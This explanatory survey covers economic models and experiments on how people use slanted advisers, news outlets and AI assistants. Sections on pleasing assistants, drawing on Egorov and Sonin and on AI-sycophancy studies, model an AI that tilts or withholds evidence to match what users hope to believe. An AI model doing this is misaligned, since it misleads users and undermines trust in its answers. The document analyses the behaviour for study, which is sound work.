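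Little of the extra effort carries over to a general-purpose assistant, which doesn't search harder because it disagrees with the user. How much it searches depends on its settings and on how much computing the company will pay for. The people who build an assistant can still have a motive to find better evidence. A campaign that wants to win over doubters, for example, has good reason to supply its assistant with evidence they will accept. Training or instructions can also lead an assistant to hide evidence, even if it has no motive of its own to do so. A user who consults an assistant with different values may therefore have evidence withheld without getting a more thorough search in return. Che and Kartik mention that people without a real opponent sometimes have someone play devil's advocate, which an assistant can do on request.

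### An aligned adviser, a better-informed one, or both

The adviser who shares a leader's aims is often not the one who knows most. In *The Choice of Political Advisors*, Migrow, Park and Squintani (2025) ask whom the leader should consult in that case. In their model, she must match a policy to conditions she can't observe directly. She has one rough signal of those conditions, which is either high or low, and each adviser has another. Consulting each adviser has a cost. Advisers can misreport their signals without penalty, and she can't verify what they tell her.

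Whether an adviser tells the truth depends on how far his report moves the decision maker's choice. Suppose she is choosing a policy from 0 to 100, and he wants it 10 points higher than the right number. If lying would raise her choice from the right number by 25 points, it would end up 15 points above what he wants. Telling the truth leaves it only 10 points below, so he is honest. In general, he tells the truth if his bias is at most half the distance his report moves her choice.

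A second adviser can disrupt this, because each report then moves the leader less, so a lie is less likely to overshoot and becomes more tempting. Suppose she also has a loyal adviser, whose bias is only 3 points but whose signal is wrong a quarter of the time. With these numbers, and assuming that advice costs little, the model gives the following results.

| Expert's bias | Whom to consult | Typical error |
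|---|---|---|
| Up to 11.9 points | Both | 20.0 points |
| 11.9 to 12.5 points | The expert only | 20.4 points |
| Above 12.5 points | The loyal adviser only | 22.9 points |

In the middle row, the leader drops the loyal adviser so that the expert will report honestly. The range is narrow here, but it would run from about 10 to 12.5 if the loyal adviser were almost as well informed as the expert. If the leader doesn't know the expert's bias, a better chance that he shares her aims can justify consulting both. Migrow and colleagues use this to explain why new leaders might first rely on experienced officials alone, then add loyal advisers once they learn that the officials' aims are closer to theirs than expected.

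An adviser can react to a rival only if he expects the leader to consult one. A chatbot usually has no access to what another chatbot told the user, so asking a second one is unlikely to make the first less honest. Employers, however, can expect staff to consult a personal AI as well as the company's. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) reports an experiment in which 69 people made a forecast, saw advice and then revised their forecast. When they saw advice from both a company AI and a personal one, they gave some weight to each and about a third to their own first forecast. The experiment also shifted the company AI's advice to offset the personal AI's error, on the assumption that people would weigh the two equally and ignore their first forecast. This made the final forecasts more accurate on average but left some error, as one would expect when that assumption is wrong.

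### An assistant that aims to please

An assistant with no aims for housing policy can still distort its answers if its training rewards it for pleasing people. In *Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice*, Egorov and Sonin (2026) model an AI that has more information than the user and whose objective includes both accuracy and how well off she believes she is. It therefore tilts its advice towards what she would like to believe.

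A small invented rule, simpler than their model, shows how this can work. The user's belief ends up halfway between her prior and the assistant's answer. The assistant chooses the answer that minimises

(answer − evidence)² + 4 × (her belief afterwards − the belief she hopes for)²,

where "evidence" is the probability that the evidence supports. The solution is

answer = evidence / 2 + hope − prior / 2.

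Suppose two users would both like to believe the housing bond has an 80% chance of lowering rents. The evidence supports 50%. One user starts out believing 80% and the other 40%.

| User | Prior | Answer she gets | Belief afterwards | Belief after an honest answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopeful and confident | 80% | 65% | 72.5% | 65% |
| Hopeful but doubtful | 40% | 85% | 62.5% | 45% |

If both vote yes whenever the chance is above half, the confident user votes yes after either answer. The doubtful user, who would have voted no after an honest answer, now votes yes. In Egorov and Sonin's model, too, distortion is milder when a person's political preferences and prior beliefs coincide, and matters most when they diverge. This runs against the usual worry about echo chambers, which is about people who already believe what they want to. Under the invented rule, such people need little reassurance,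 so the assistant gains less by distorting its answers to them.

Both users in the table are naive, meaning they take the answer at face value. A sophisticated user who knew the rule could work backwards from 85% to the true 50%. She would still learn less than from an honest assistant, because the answer moves by only 5 points when the evidence moves by 10. If she can interpret a phrase like "very likely" only to within 5 points, she knows the evidence only to within 10. Sophisticated users in Egorov and Sonin's model also filter out the predictable tilt but learn less, because the AI makes its messages less responsive to the facts. Egorov and Sonin also find that greater sophistication helps users interpret the messages but can make the messages themselves worse. Better-informed people get more informative advice with less political tilt.

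Naive users can also come to disagree about the facts only because they have different hopes. Suppose two people both start at 50%, one hoping for 80% and the other for 20%, and the evidence again supports 50%. Under the invented rule, they hear 80% and 20% and end up believing 65% and 35%.

This does not mean that a flattering assistant always divides people. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) has a simple model in which two users start with different beliefs and the assistant shifts each answer towards the user's side. The gap between them changes by

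weight on the advice × (2 × unexpected shift − starting gap).

Suppose two users start 40 points apart and give the assistant's advice half the weight. If they expect the flattery and discount it correctly, the gap shrinks to 20 points, because both are learning from the same evidence. If each answer leans 10 points further towards the user than they expect, the gap shrinks only to 30. The two move apart only if the flattery exceeds their expectations by more than 20 points, half the starting gap. People who begin in agreement have no gap to close, so any unexpected flattery in opposite directions separates them. *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (2026) reports an experimental finding by Conlon and Schwardmann that fits this account. AI advice brought people's choices closer together on average, even though it was measurably sycophantic.

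Egorov and Sonin also suggest a way to measure how responsive an AI is to the facts when a researcher can't change the facts. The researcher varies users' stated preferences and prior beliefs, one at a time. Under the invented rule, raising the stated hope by 10 points raises the answer by 10, and raising the stated prior by 10 lowers it by 5, so the two changes together raise it by 5. Raising hope, prior and evidence by 10 each would raise the answer by 10, so the evidence must account for the other 5.

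### Competition between assistants

All the models so far take the advisers' aims as given and focus on how the user should cope with them. In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) ask whether competition among several assistants can instead get a user good advice, even though none of them shares her aims.

In their game, each company first commits to a "conversation rule", which in practice means a trained model with its instructions. The user sees how each assistant behaves, decides how to question them, talks to all of them, and then acts. Each company cares about what she does, and in equilibrium none could do better by changing its rule alone. The commitment is an important difference from cheap talk, where the adviser picks his words after learning the facts. A released model has fixed weights, so users can learn its habits. Collina and colleagues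 expect cheap-talk models to become more relevant as assistants change more over time.

The main condition is that the user's utility, meaning the score she gives to each act in each state of the world, lies approximately within the convex hull of the assistants' utilities. Picture each assistant's aims as a pin in a board, with a rubber band stretched around all the pins. The convex hull is everything inside the band, which is every point you can reach by taking a weighted average of the pins. The user can be inside the band without being near any pin. In symbols, there must be weights w that are not negative and add up to one, and a constant c, such that

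|w₁ × U₁ + … + wₖ × Uₖ + c − u| ≤ ε

for every act and every state, where the U's are the assistants' utilities, u is the user's and ε is a small error. Collina and colleagues give the example of a doctor who consults AI models sponsored by drug companies. Each model favours good treatment but also its sponsor's drugs. If all the relevant companies take part, the sales motives cancel out in the average and leave the doctor's own aim.

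When the condition holds and a perfectly aligned assistant could teach the user which act is best, every equilibrium gives her at least what that assistant would have given her, minus 2ε, even if she doesn't know the weights.

Their courtroom example, in which a judge hears from a prosecutor and a defence lawyer, shows why competition is necessary. The defendant is guilty with probability two thirds. Both lawyers know the truth, and an AI assistant with the same aims could take the place of either one. The prosecutor gets 2 points if the judge convicts a guilty defendant, 1 if she convicts an innocent one and nothing if she acquits. The defence lawyer gets 2 points if the judge acquits an innocent defendant, 1 if she acquits a guilty one and nothing if she convicts. The judge's score is the sum of the lawyers' scores, so she gets 2 for a correct verdict and 1 for a wrong one.

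Suppose each lawyer acts as though the other didn't exist. The prosecutor says nothing useful, because the judge would convict on the prior alone. The defence says "innocent" for every innocent defendant and for half of the guilty ones. When the judge hears "innocent", guilt and innocence are equally likely, and she breaks the tie by acquitting.

| What the judge learns | Prosecutor | Defence | Judge |
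|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, so she always convicts | 1.67 | 0 | 1.67 |
| What each lawyer would say if alone | 0.67 | 1.00 | 1.67 |
| The full truth | 1.33 | 0.67 | 2.00 |

In the second row the judge has heard from both lawyers and is no better off than with no advice at all. But this can't last if the lawyers take each other into account, because the prosecutor would double his score by revealing the truth. If both said nothing, the defence would gain by revealing it. The general proof uses the same reasoning. The judge's score is made up of the lawyers' scores, so whenever revealing the truth would raise hers, it must also raise at least one lawyer's.

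Getting one opinion from each side is therefore enough only if the assistants' makers respond to what the other assistants reveal.

Collina and colleagues also prove versions with weaker assumptions. In one, the user reports her honest beliefs in each round of the conversation and usually picks the best act. In another, she compares all the assistants in advance and then consults only the best one.

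They tested the convex-hull condition by measuring how closely weighted combinations of AI answers could match a target. For 1,000 ethical scenarios, the target was the answers of a language model told to judge like an ordinary person, and the "assistants" were 100 rewordings of the same instruction. The best combination had about 52% less squared error than the best single assistant. For film ratings, where the target was the average rating by real people, the reduction was 71% to 75%. A simple average did worse than the best single assistant on films, so having many assistants doesn't help if one merely averages their answers. On Pew opinion surveys, combinations of nine language models also came closer to individual respondents' answers than the best single model did.

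These tests support the idea that a varied set of models can surround a target that no single model matches. They are weaker evidence about the market, because the first two used reworded prompts rather than rival products. All of them also measured the models' answers, whereas the theorem concerns what companies want users to do. The theorem requires the error to be small for every act and state, but the tests report average errors.

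Collina and colleagues also simulated the version in which the user picks one assistant, with up to six assistants and a few possible states. Even in the worst equilibrium, the user did at least as well as the theory guarantees. In most cases, adding a second assistant brought a large gain. According to the conference abstract of *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, competition does not always improve the user's outcome when the convex-hull condition fails.

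### One public assistant or one for each user

Real assistants serve many people who want different things. A follow-up paper, *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026), compares companies that can set a separate conversation rule for each user (for example, through a chatbot with memory) to companies that must offer everyone the same rule (for example, through a downloadable model).

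One of their proofs shows how a shared rule can fail, and it can easily be recast as an election. Two parties each run an assistant that knows where people should vote. There are 20 polling places, and a voter who doesn't know which is hers does better to stay at home than to guess. Each party gains 1 point if its own supporter finds the right place and 3 points if the other party's supporter stays at home. If an assistant must tell everybody the same thing, revealing the location gains its party 1 point but loses it 3, because the other party's supporter can then vote too. Both assistants therefore stay silent, and nobody votes.

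If the assistants can tell users apart, each party tells its own supporter where to go. Both voters get the truth, but each party now scores 1 instead of 3. Collina and colleagues compare this to the known result that firms compete away their profits when they can offer each customer a different price.

The general result requires that each company's aims split into separate parts, one for each user, and that each user's utility be close to a weighted combination of the parts that concern her. Then, in every equilibrium with personalization, each user does nearly as well as she would with a perfectly aligned assistant that knew only what all the relevant companies know. New users with unusual aims don't weaken this guarantee for the others. With a shared rule, each company's aims must meet the stronger condition of being a weighted combination of what users want. Even then, one new user can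 ruin the outcome for everybody.

Personalization looks much better here than in Egorov and Sonin's model because users in the competition model interpret everything correctly and choose whichever assistant leads them to the best decisions. In Egorov and Sonin's model, the AI adapts to please its users, and some of them don't notice. Competition matters too. Collina and colleagues cite earlier work in which a single adviser exploits listeners by speaking to each of them privately.

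They checked the conditions on Pew surveys from 2017 and 2021, treating demographic groups as users and language models as companies. Adding models improved the match, but the "very conservative" were always the hardest political group to match. Across the different ways of dividing people, the hardest groups had errors 5% to 20% above the average. Errors were about 30% to 40% larger under the stronger condition. Most single models also left some group almost uncovered under that condition, though adding one or two more models largely fixed this. The models' answers come from a 2023 dataset, so the models are several generations old.

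### When every assistant leans the same way

The convex-hull condition fails when all the assistants lean the same way from the user. The voter from the earlier example gives the bond a 60% chance of lowering rents and considers a failed bond and a missed chance equally bad. Suppose the evidence will support a chance of 30%, 60% or 90%, each equally likely, and two assistants know which. One treats a failed bond as twice as bad as a missed chance, so it favours yes only above 67%. The other treats it as three times as bad, so it favours yes only above 75%. In any weighted average of their aims, a failed bond is between two and three times as bad as a missed chance, so no average matches the voter's aims.

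Both assistants can say "no" whether the chance is 30% or 60%, so a voter who hears "no" puts it at 45% and votes no. At 60% she would have preferred yes, but neither assistant gains by telling her. She votes correctly 67% of the time, compared with 73% if she knew the evidence. A third assistant that regards a missed chance as twice as bad as a failed bond would reveal the 60%, because it wants a yes vote in that case. Adding this assistant puts the voter inside the band, and she learns all she needs.

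So the voter needs at least one assistant that leans the other way from the rest. Ten assistants on the same side of her would help her no more than two. This reasoning covers only differences in values. If all the assistants have learned the same false claim about rents, competition gives them a reason to tell her that claim, and she ends up confidently wrong.

Consulting only one assistant has a similar effect, unless the user has compared it with the others. A judge who heard only the prosecutor, or only the defence, would score 1.67, the same as with no advice. If the game lets the user pick one assistant after a trial period, she is safe because any company could win her over with a more informative one. A hospital could run such a trial by checking diagnoses against later results. A voter rarely finds out whether rents would have fallen without the bond, so she can judge assistants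 by little except how convincing or agreeable they sound.

The model also assumes that a company cares about the user's decision even when she uses a rival's assistant. A drug company or a political party would, but a company that mainly wants subscriptions cares whether users choose its assistant. It has a reason to inform them only if they choose the assistant that informs them best.

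## What media economics predicts for a market of slanted sources

Economists have long modelled news outlets that care only about attracting an audience, and in the simplest of these models competition does no harm. Gentzkow and colleagues show that if all readers want accurate news and share the same beliefs and values, such an outlet has no reason to slant, with or without a rival. Even two outlets that both want to push readers to the left end up reporting honestly, because readers go to whichever slants less and the outlets, unlike the lawyers in the courtroom, lose money when people stop listening.

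If a competitive market stays slanted, something about its readers or the news itself must be keeping it slanted. Economists disagree about what that is, and therefore about whether more competition helps.

### Readers who enjoy agreement

Mullainathan and Shleifer (2005), in *The Market for News*, assume that readers enjoy news that fits what they already believe, although they also dislike heavy slant. Outlets have no politics and want only profit. A reader's satisfaction is

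value of news − χ × slant² − φ × (report − belief)² − price,

where slant is the difference between the report and the evidence, χ is her dislike of slant and φ is her taste for confirmation. The taste for confirmation drives everything that follows. If φ is zero, nobody slants.

Suppose opinions of the housing bond range from −10 (a disaster) to +10 (a triumph), and the evidence puts it at +2. If readers dislike slant as much as they dislike being contradicted, an outlet picks a target opinion and prints a figure halfway between that opinion and the evidence.

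| Readers' opinions | Papers | What they print | What someone who reads everything learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at +10 | One | 6 | 6 |
| All at +10 | Two | 6 and 6 | 6 |
| Evenly spread from −10 to +10 | One | 1 | 1 |
| Evenly spread from −10 to +10 | Two | −6.5 and 8.5 | 2 |

When readers all hold the same view, competition lowers a newspaper's price but does not change its slant. Mullainathan and Shleifer expect this on topics such as crime or an unpopular foreign country. When readers disagree, a single paper aims for the middle of its audience, but two rivals aim for −15 and +15, positions more extreme than any reader's. The paper at +15 reports 8.5, although even the bond's keenest supporter would rather read 6.

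The papers take such extreme positions because they compete on price. Two similar papers have to undercut each other, but two very different papers can charge more because their readers won't switch to save a little money. A paper that moves outwards loses some readers in the middle, but up to a point the higher price more than makes up for the loss. A single owner of two papers would not slant either one beyond the views of the most extreme readers. This matters for assistants because many are free or cost about the same. If prices were fixed, two rivals in this model would compete only for readers, which would draw them towards the middle.

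New outlets can also change the slant of existing ones. Mullainathan and Shleifer warn that bringing more Western news into the Arab world might push Al Jazeera to more extreme positions, because Western news would mostly attract people who already sympathised with it.

The last row of the table shows the benefit of opposite slants. In the model, papers slant only by omitting facts. Mullainathan and Shleifer imagine two stories about a rise in US unemployment. One reports that it has reached 6.3%, without the earlier figure. The other reports that it inched up by 0.2 points, without the level. Someone who reads both can work out that it rose from 6.1% to 6.3%. Similarly, a reader of both bond stories gets all the evidence, while a reader of two papers with the same slant finds the same facts missing from each. Cross-checking works less well when both papers omit some of the same facts.

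A reader who knew a paper's target would need only one paper, because doubling the reported 8.5 and subtracting the target of 15 gives 2. Mullainathan and Shleifer's careful reader accepts the printed facts without making this correction, and so needs the second paper.

### Readers who want only the truth

That careful reader is too rare to affect what the papers print. *News Consumption and Media Bias* (Xiang and Sarvary, 2007) models a market with many such readers, who want only the truth, alongside others who want news that agrees with them. Outlets seek profit from both groups, and the presence of truth-seekers can make the slant worse.

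Outlets in this model can slant a story only so far. Each has room for a fixed number of facts. It can gather that many at no cost and print them all, or pay to gather twice as many and choose among them. Suppose 35% of the facts favour the bond, and an outlet wants 80% of its story to favour it. Even if the outlet pays for the extra facts and prints every favourable one, they fill only 70% of the space. A reader who sees 70% and knows the outlet was aiming for 80% can work out that the true figure is 35%. If the true figure is equally likely to be anything from 0% to 100%, an outlet misses its target half the time, whatever the target is. One that aims for 80%, for example, succeeds only when the true figure is between 40% and 90%. Someone who reads two outlets learns the true figure whenever either one misses, which happens more often the further apart their targets are.

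If partisan readers' beliefs range from 40 to 60 and slanting is cheap, the model gives the following results.

| Truth-seekers per 100 partisan readers | What the two outlets aim for | Where the truth can lie if both outlets hit their aims |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35 and 65 | 32.5 to 67.5 |
| 50 | 20 and 80 | 40 to 60 |
| 100 | 5 and 95 | 47.5 to 52.5 |

Truth-seekers who care enough about avoiding errors buy both newspapers, so the newspapers compete only for partisans. The more truth-seekers there are, the more each newspaper gains from a high price, and the newspapers keep prices high by making their slants more different. As a result, truth-seekers pay more but are better informed.

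They learn more than they would from a mildly slanted pair, but not more than they would from an honest outlet, which would simply print the true figure. Xiang and Sarvary find that one outlet does print it when gathering extra facts is expensive and few readers are truth-seekers. Their result also depends on readers knowing exactly what each outlet aims for. Xiang and Sarvary accept that slant reduces what people learn when outlets' positions are unclear, or when it comes from a motive other than profit, such as an owner's politics.

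As evidence, Xiang and Sarvary point out that the share of Americans who followed both CNN and Fox News grew by roughly 2.5% between 2000 and 2004, while each channel's most trusting viewers became more politically extreme. Two trends over four years are weak evidence that the first caused the second.

### Outlets that want to look competent

Slant can also arise even when readers don't enjoy having their views confirmed. In a model by Gentzkow and Shapiro (2006), which Xiang and Sarvary summarise, readers can't tell directly which outlets are good, so they treat a report that fits their expectations as a sign of quality. Outlets want a reputation for quality, so they slant their reports towards what their readers expect.

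An invented example shows why the readers' inference is reasonable. Readers are 80% sure that the bond will work. Half of all outlets are excellent and always report the truth. The other half are ordinary, and their evidence points the right way 90% of the time. If readers assume that every outlet reports honestly, a story that the bond will work raises their estimate of the chance that the outlet is excellent from 50% to 52%. A story that the bond will fail lowers it to 43%, because readers think failure is unlikely and only ordinary outlets make mistakes.

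An ordinary outlet that shares the readers' prior and has evidence of failure should put the chance of failure at 69%, but it protects its reputation by reporting that the bond will work.

That changes if readers later learn what happened. An outlet that got it wrong can't be excellent, so its reputation falls to zero. With these numbers, honesty becomes the better policy once readers have at least a 30% chance of finding out. Competition also helps, because a rival that reports the truth can expose the error. In Gentzkow and Shapiro's model, then, slant is more likely where readers can't check the facts. This restraint is weak for the housing bond because voters rarely learn the outcome.

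### Outlets that choose what to cover

In *Media Competition and Social Disagreement*, Perego and Yuksel (2022) model a market in which disagreement grows even though no outlet slants its news. Readers update their beliefs correctly and want information that helps them vote for policies that suit them. Outlets want profit, but each has limited space, so covering one issue well means covering others less. In a draft of the article, Perego and Yuksel (2021) give the example of a health bill that could improve care, widen the budget deficit and redistribute income. Everyone wants better care, but people differ on the deficit and redistribution.

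A single outlet sells to the whole public by covering the quality of care. When more outlets enter, each serves a smaller and more similar group, so it gives more space to the issues that group cares about. With very many outlets, each reader finds one with exactly the mix of coverage she wants. Perego and Yuksel call this the "Daily Me", a phrase from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. Solving their equations for the two extremes in a large society gives these figures.

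| | One outlet | Very many outlets |
|---|---|---|
| Value to a reader of her own news | 100 | 141 |
| Average correlation between two readers' opinions of the bill | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Benefit to a reader from how other people vote | 100 | 71 |

Each reader is better informed about what matters to her and pays less for news. But she has only one vote, and the other voters now know less about the issue they all share. Perego and Yuksel prove that in a large enough society this loss outweighs both gains, so everyone can expect to be worse off. Even a bill that everyone would support if fully informed becomes less likely to pass.

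The result depends on people having different priorities and being able to learn only a limited amount. If outlets could convey an unlimited amount, they would all supply the same complete account. The result still holds if readers divide a fixed amount of time among several outlets, or if competition leads them to learn somewhat more in total.

Readers who disagree in this model could therefore each have an accurate picture of a different part of the bill. In *Manufactured Ignorance*, Jann and Schottmüller (2025) describe a market in which readers do lose knowledge. Outlets deliberately make their reporting less informative so that readers can't easily swap one for another, which keeps prices up. The readers in this market start with no bias, but they want to know what their neighbours think as well as what is true.

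### How mistaken beliefs survive

Competition might still correct people's mistakes in time, as long as they keep consulting sources. Suen's 2004 paper explains why people with strong priors prefer like-minded advisers, and argues that this preference can make mistaken beliefs persist even when people want only to choose well. This happens because the advice is coarse, naming an option without showing how strong the evidence is. Coarse advice from a like-minded adviser usually confirms what people already think, so they learn slowly, and if information is costly they may never learn at all.

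For example, two camps of equal size disagree about whether the bond will lower rents. One gives it a probability of 80% and the other 20%, and the bond will in fact lower them. Everyone asks one source that is biased by commission and has the answer half the time, determined separately for each person.

| | Camp that is right | Camp that is mistaken | Gap between the averages | Correct votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
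| Before asking | 80% | 20% | 60 points | 50% |
| After asking a like-minded source | 89% | Half at 100%, half at 11% | 33 points | 75% |
| After asking an opposed source | Half at 100%, half at 67% | 33% | 50 points | 50% |

Like-minded sources close more of the gap than opposed sources, because half of the mistaken camp hears its own side's source concede that the bond will work, which is proof. Opposed sources move the whole mistaken camp, but only to 33%, so nobody in either camp changes their vote. If the sources were biased by omission, the last two rows would swap.

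But the mistaken camp has split. The half that heard no concession is now at 11%, and the gap between that half and the other camp has grown from 60 points to 78. Comparing the camps' averages would therefore show that belief polarization had fallen, even though it had risen among the people who still disagreed.

The outcome depends on whether the people at 11% ask again. Suppose that each time they ask, a like-minded source has a fresh 50% chance of having the answer, and that they ask only if doing so raises their chance of a correct vote by at least 5 percentage points. The first consultation raises that chance by 10 points and the second by 5.6, but a third would raise it by only 2.9. So a quarter of the mistaken camp stops after two answers, 94% sure of something false, despite making no error of reasoning. If the second answer only repeats the first because the source still lacks the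 same facts, half of the camp stays mistaken however often it asks.

Opposed sources do better when people consult them repeatedly. Three fresh answers would bring the whole mistaken camp to 67%, enough to change its vote. They would also cause an eighth of the other camp to give up a correct belief. But the mistaken camp has little reason to start asking, because the first answer can't change anybody's vote.

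### Where assistants differ from newspapers

A newspaper prints the same story for everyone, so rivals and critics can find its mistakes, but an assistant answers in private. Unless the user publishes the answer, rivals can't expose its mistakes, which weakens the restraint on slant in Gentzkow and Shapiro's model. Private answers also make it harder to learn an assistant's usual position, which Xiang and Sarvary's truth-seekers need to know. In the two-camp example, if the mistaken camp all read one newspaper, either all of its members would see the concession or none would. With separate answers, some members can learn the truth while others using the same assistant become surer of the mistake.

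In Mullainathan and Shleifer's model, a personalized assistant that knows a user's opinion can slant its answers toward that opinion instead of toward a whole audience. The supporter at +10 then gets 6, closer to the evidence than the 8.5 her newspaper would print. But a second personalized assistant also gives her 6 and leaves out the same facts, because each user is in effect a market in which everybody agrees. Consulting both therefore no longer cancels the slant, and she would have to ask at least one of them without revealing what she thinks. In Perego and Yuksel's model, personalization would also produce the "Daily Me" without many companies, because one product could cover a different mix of issues for each user.

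Unlike a newspaper reader, a user can ask follow-up questions, which works in her favour. She can ask an assistant for the strongest evidence on the other side, and so get something like the coverage of two opposed newspapers from one product. She can also ask which study an answer rests on. If an opposed assistant has been bluffing and then admits that it has no study, it becomes as useful as a neutral source that admits its ignorance. Follow-up questions also ease the limit on learning that drives Perego and Yuksel's result. They don't help a user who enjoys agreement and doesn't ask them.

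Finally, people use the same assistant for many tasks. Someone who picks one because it writes good code is unlikely to leave over its view of a housing bond, so a company gains less from slanting towards her politics and loses less from misjudging them. Companies can also avoid a price war by setting their products apart by price, speed or skill at particular jobs instead of by politics. A user who has seen an assistant's code run correctly already has evidence of its quality, so the company has less need to build its reputation with her by having the assistant agree with her about rents. She may also trust its answer about rents too much, because success at coding is weak evidence that it is right about housing.

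## Laboratory tests of how people choose between biased sources

The theory predicts which slant a user should look for, but not whether she will choose it. Observing people's news habits can't settle this, because an observer doesn't know readers' priors, how well informed each outlet is or whether readers want information at all. Experimenters therefore replace politics with something people don't care about, such as the colour of a ball. They tell participants the prior and the exact slant of each source, and pay them for correct guesses, so they can tell when somebody has chosen the wrong source.

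### Four rules for choosing an adviser

Charness and colleagues ran their experiment with 344 people at the University of California, Santa Barbara. In each round, participants saw an urn of 20 green and orange balls on a screen. The more common colour made up 70%, 75% or 80% of the balls, which set participants' prior. They then chose one of two computerised advisers, one leaning towards green and the other towards orange, and guessed the colour of one ball that a computer had drawn from the urn. Participants earned $10 if their guess in one randomly chosen round was correct.

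In six rounds the advisers were biased by commission, as in the worked model, and knew the answer 70% of the time. In six others they were biased by the milder form of omission, in which an adviser revealed the ball 70% of the time if it was the adviser's own colour and 30% of the time if it was the other colour, and otherwise sent a blank message. Under this form of omission the opposed adviser is still better, but the like-minded one now helps even a user with a prior of 80%. These probabilities imply the following success rates for someone who makes the best use of each adviser.

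| Adviser | Correct guesses, prior 70% | Correct guesses, prior 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Like-minded, by commission | 91% | 94% |
| Opposed, by commission | 79% | 80% |
| Like-minded, by omission | 79% | 86% |
| Opposed, by omission | 91% | 94% |

Participants chose the better adviser 64% of the time under commission and 52% of the time under omission, which is barely better than chance. They understood the task, since they chose the more informative adviser 89% of the time in two control rounds where both advisers leaned the same way. In the other rounds, participants who chose the better adviser improved on their prior about seven times as much as those who chose the worse one.

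The 64% figure overstates how well participants understood the choice, because someone who always picks the like-minded adviser will be right in every commission round without understanding why. Each participant faced both kinds of bias, so Charness and colleagues could distinguish such people from those who understood the choice. They found that 70% of participants followed one of four rules in at least 10 of their 12 choices, compared with about 8% of simulated participants who chose at random.

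| Rule | Right under commission? | Right under omission? | Share of those following a rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the better adviser | Yes | Yes | 35% |
| Confirmation-seeking: always choose the like-minded adviser | Yes | No | 35% |
| Contradiction-seeking: always choose the opposed adviser | No | Yes | 17% |
| Certainty-seeking: choose the adviser more likely to settle the question | No | No | 13% |

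So only about a quarter of all participants reliably chose well. People did better under bias by commission than under bias by omission, mainly because confirmation-seekers outnumbered contradiction-seekers by two to one. If everyone had followed their rule perfectly, 70% of the group in the table would have chosen well under commission and 52% under omission.

### Reasons that sound right

A participant might sensibly avoid the better adviser if she expected to misread its messages. To check this, Charness and colleagues assigned advisers to about half of the participants in a further set of rounds. Everyone did better with the adviser that the theory recommends. Confirmation-seekers had achieved 41% of the possible improvement over their prior when they chose for themselves, and would have achieved 77% with the better adviser every time. They used information less well than other participants,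 but most of their loss came from choosing the worse adviser.

Mistaken beliefs about the messages didn't explain the choices either. Participants stated how likely each colour was after every possible message, and these answers show which adviser they should have preferred given their own beliefs. When advisers were biased by omission, 35% of confirmation-seekers gave answers that favoured the opposed adviser, yet they almost never chose it.

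Charness and colleagues had participants explain their reasoning as advice for a future participant, with a bonus for the most useful advice. Confirmation-seekers often argued that the best adviser is the one most accurate about the likelier colour, since that colour will usually come up. But a participant who would have guessed that colour anyway gains little from hearing it confirmed. Contradiction-seekers argued that participants need no help with the likelier colour because "luck is on your side", so the adviser should be good at spotting the unlikely one. This is partly right, but it overlooks that an adviser can also report the unlikely colour falsely. Participants who chose well tended to add that a report of the unlikely colour is most useful when it can't be wrong.

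These are errors of reasoning, and people who reason well make fewer of them. Among participants who scored in the top quarter on a set of logic and pattern puzzles, 52% followed the best rule and 14% were confirmation-seekers. In the bottom quarter, 13% followed the best rule and 30% were confirmation-seekers.

### When one adviser knows more

Montanari and Nunnari tested their prediction about unequal sources on 201 Americans recruited online. The task was similar, with blue and red balls and experts that were all biased by commission. Each participant faced one of four combinations of prior and reliability five times.

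| Prior | Like-minded expert has the answer | Opposed expert has the answer | Better choice | Chose the like-minded expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50% of the time | 50% of the time | Like-minded | 66% |
| 80% | 50% of the time | 50% of the time | Like-minded | 70% |
| 60% | 30% of the time | 70% of the time | Opposed | 24% |
| 80% | 30% of the time | 70% of the time | Like-minded | 24% |

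Participants responded strongly to reliability but showed no detectable response to the prior. In the last row, they chose the wrong expert about three quarters of the time and guessed less accurately than if they had ignored the experts and always named the more common colour. Experience didn't help, even though participants learned the colour of the ball after every round. They chose the like-minded expert 26% of the time in the first round and 28% in the last.

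The simplest explanation is that people consult whichever source is more often informed, even when their prior is strong enough to make that a mistake. Montanari and Nunnari connect this to base-rate neglect, the well-documented tendency to give too little weight to how likely something was to begin with. They also consider a preference for certainty, which could explain choosing the opposed expert in the last row, who settles the question 56% of the time, compared with 6% for the like-minded one. But people who wanted certainty should have acted on it when they got it, and many participants didn't.

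A like-minded expert's advice was conclusive when it contradicted the prior, but participants followed it only 83% of the time. When the opposed expert contradicted a prior of 80%, participants should have stuck with their first guess, but they followed the expert 62% of the time. Their stated beliefs also gave too little weight to like-minded experts and too much to opposed ones. After a like-minded expert had ruled out a colour, participants on average still gave that colour a probability of 14% to 31%, depending on the condition. After a well-informed opposed expert had said "red", those with a prior of 80% put the chance of blue at 36%, when it was really 55%.

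These participants discounted the one message that makes a like-minded source that bluffs useful, and they gave too much weight to the routine objections of an opposed source. A user like them would gain less from following the advice to consult a like-minded assistant than the theory predicts, and could end up worse off by asking an opposed one.

In the first two rows, about two thirds of choices were correct, but people seeking to confirm their beliefs would have made the same choices. Without a condition in which the experts were biased by omission, nobody can tell how many participants chose correctly for the right reason.

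### Correcting for a slant in plain view

Calford and Chakraborty (2022), in *The Value of and Demand for Diverse News Sources*, report a much more favourable result. A computer drew seven numbers between 1 and 100, and students at Purdue University guessed their average after seeing three of them. Sometimes the three were all 50 or below, or all above 50, much as a reader's newspapers might all lean the same way. A student who saw 10, 20 and 30 and forgot about the unseen numbers would guess 20. The best guess is about 37, because each of the four unseen numbers is 50.5 on average.

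Of the 54 students who saw one-sided numbers at least three times, 34 (63%) showed no consistent bias in their guesses. Nine leaned towards the numbers they had seen, and the other 11 leaned the opposite way, as if a run of low numbers meant high ones were due. Students with no consistent bias could still guess badly, for example too high in one round and too low in the next. Students new to the task missed the best guess by about 7 points after one-sided numbers, compared with 5 after a mixture.

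Another 30 students saw one number and chose whether the next two should both come from the same half of the range as the first, both from the other half, or one from each half. When all options cost the same, about 90% of choices led to a mixture of high and low numbers. When a mixture cost $1 to $1.40 more, about 20% of choices still led to one.

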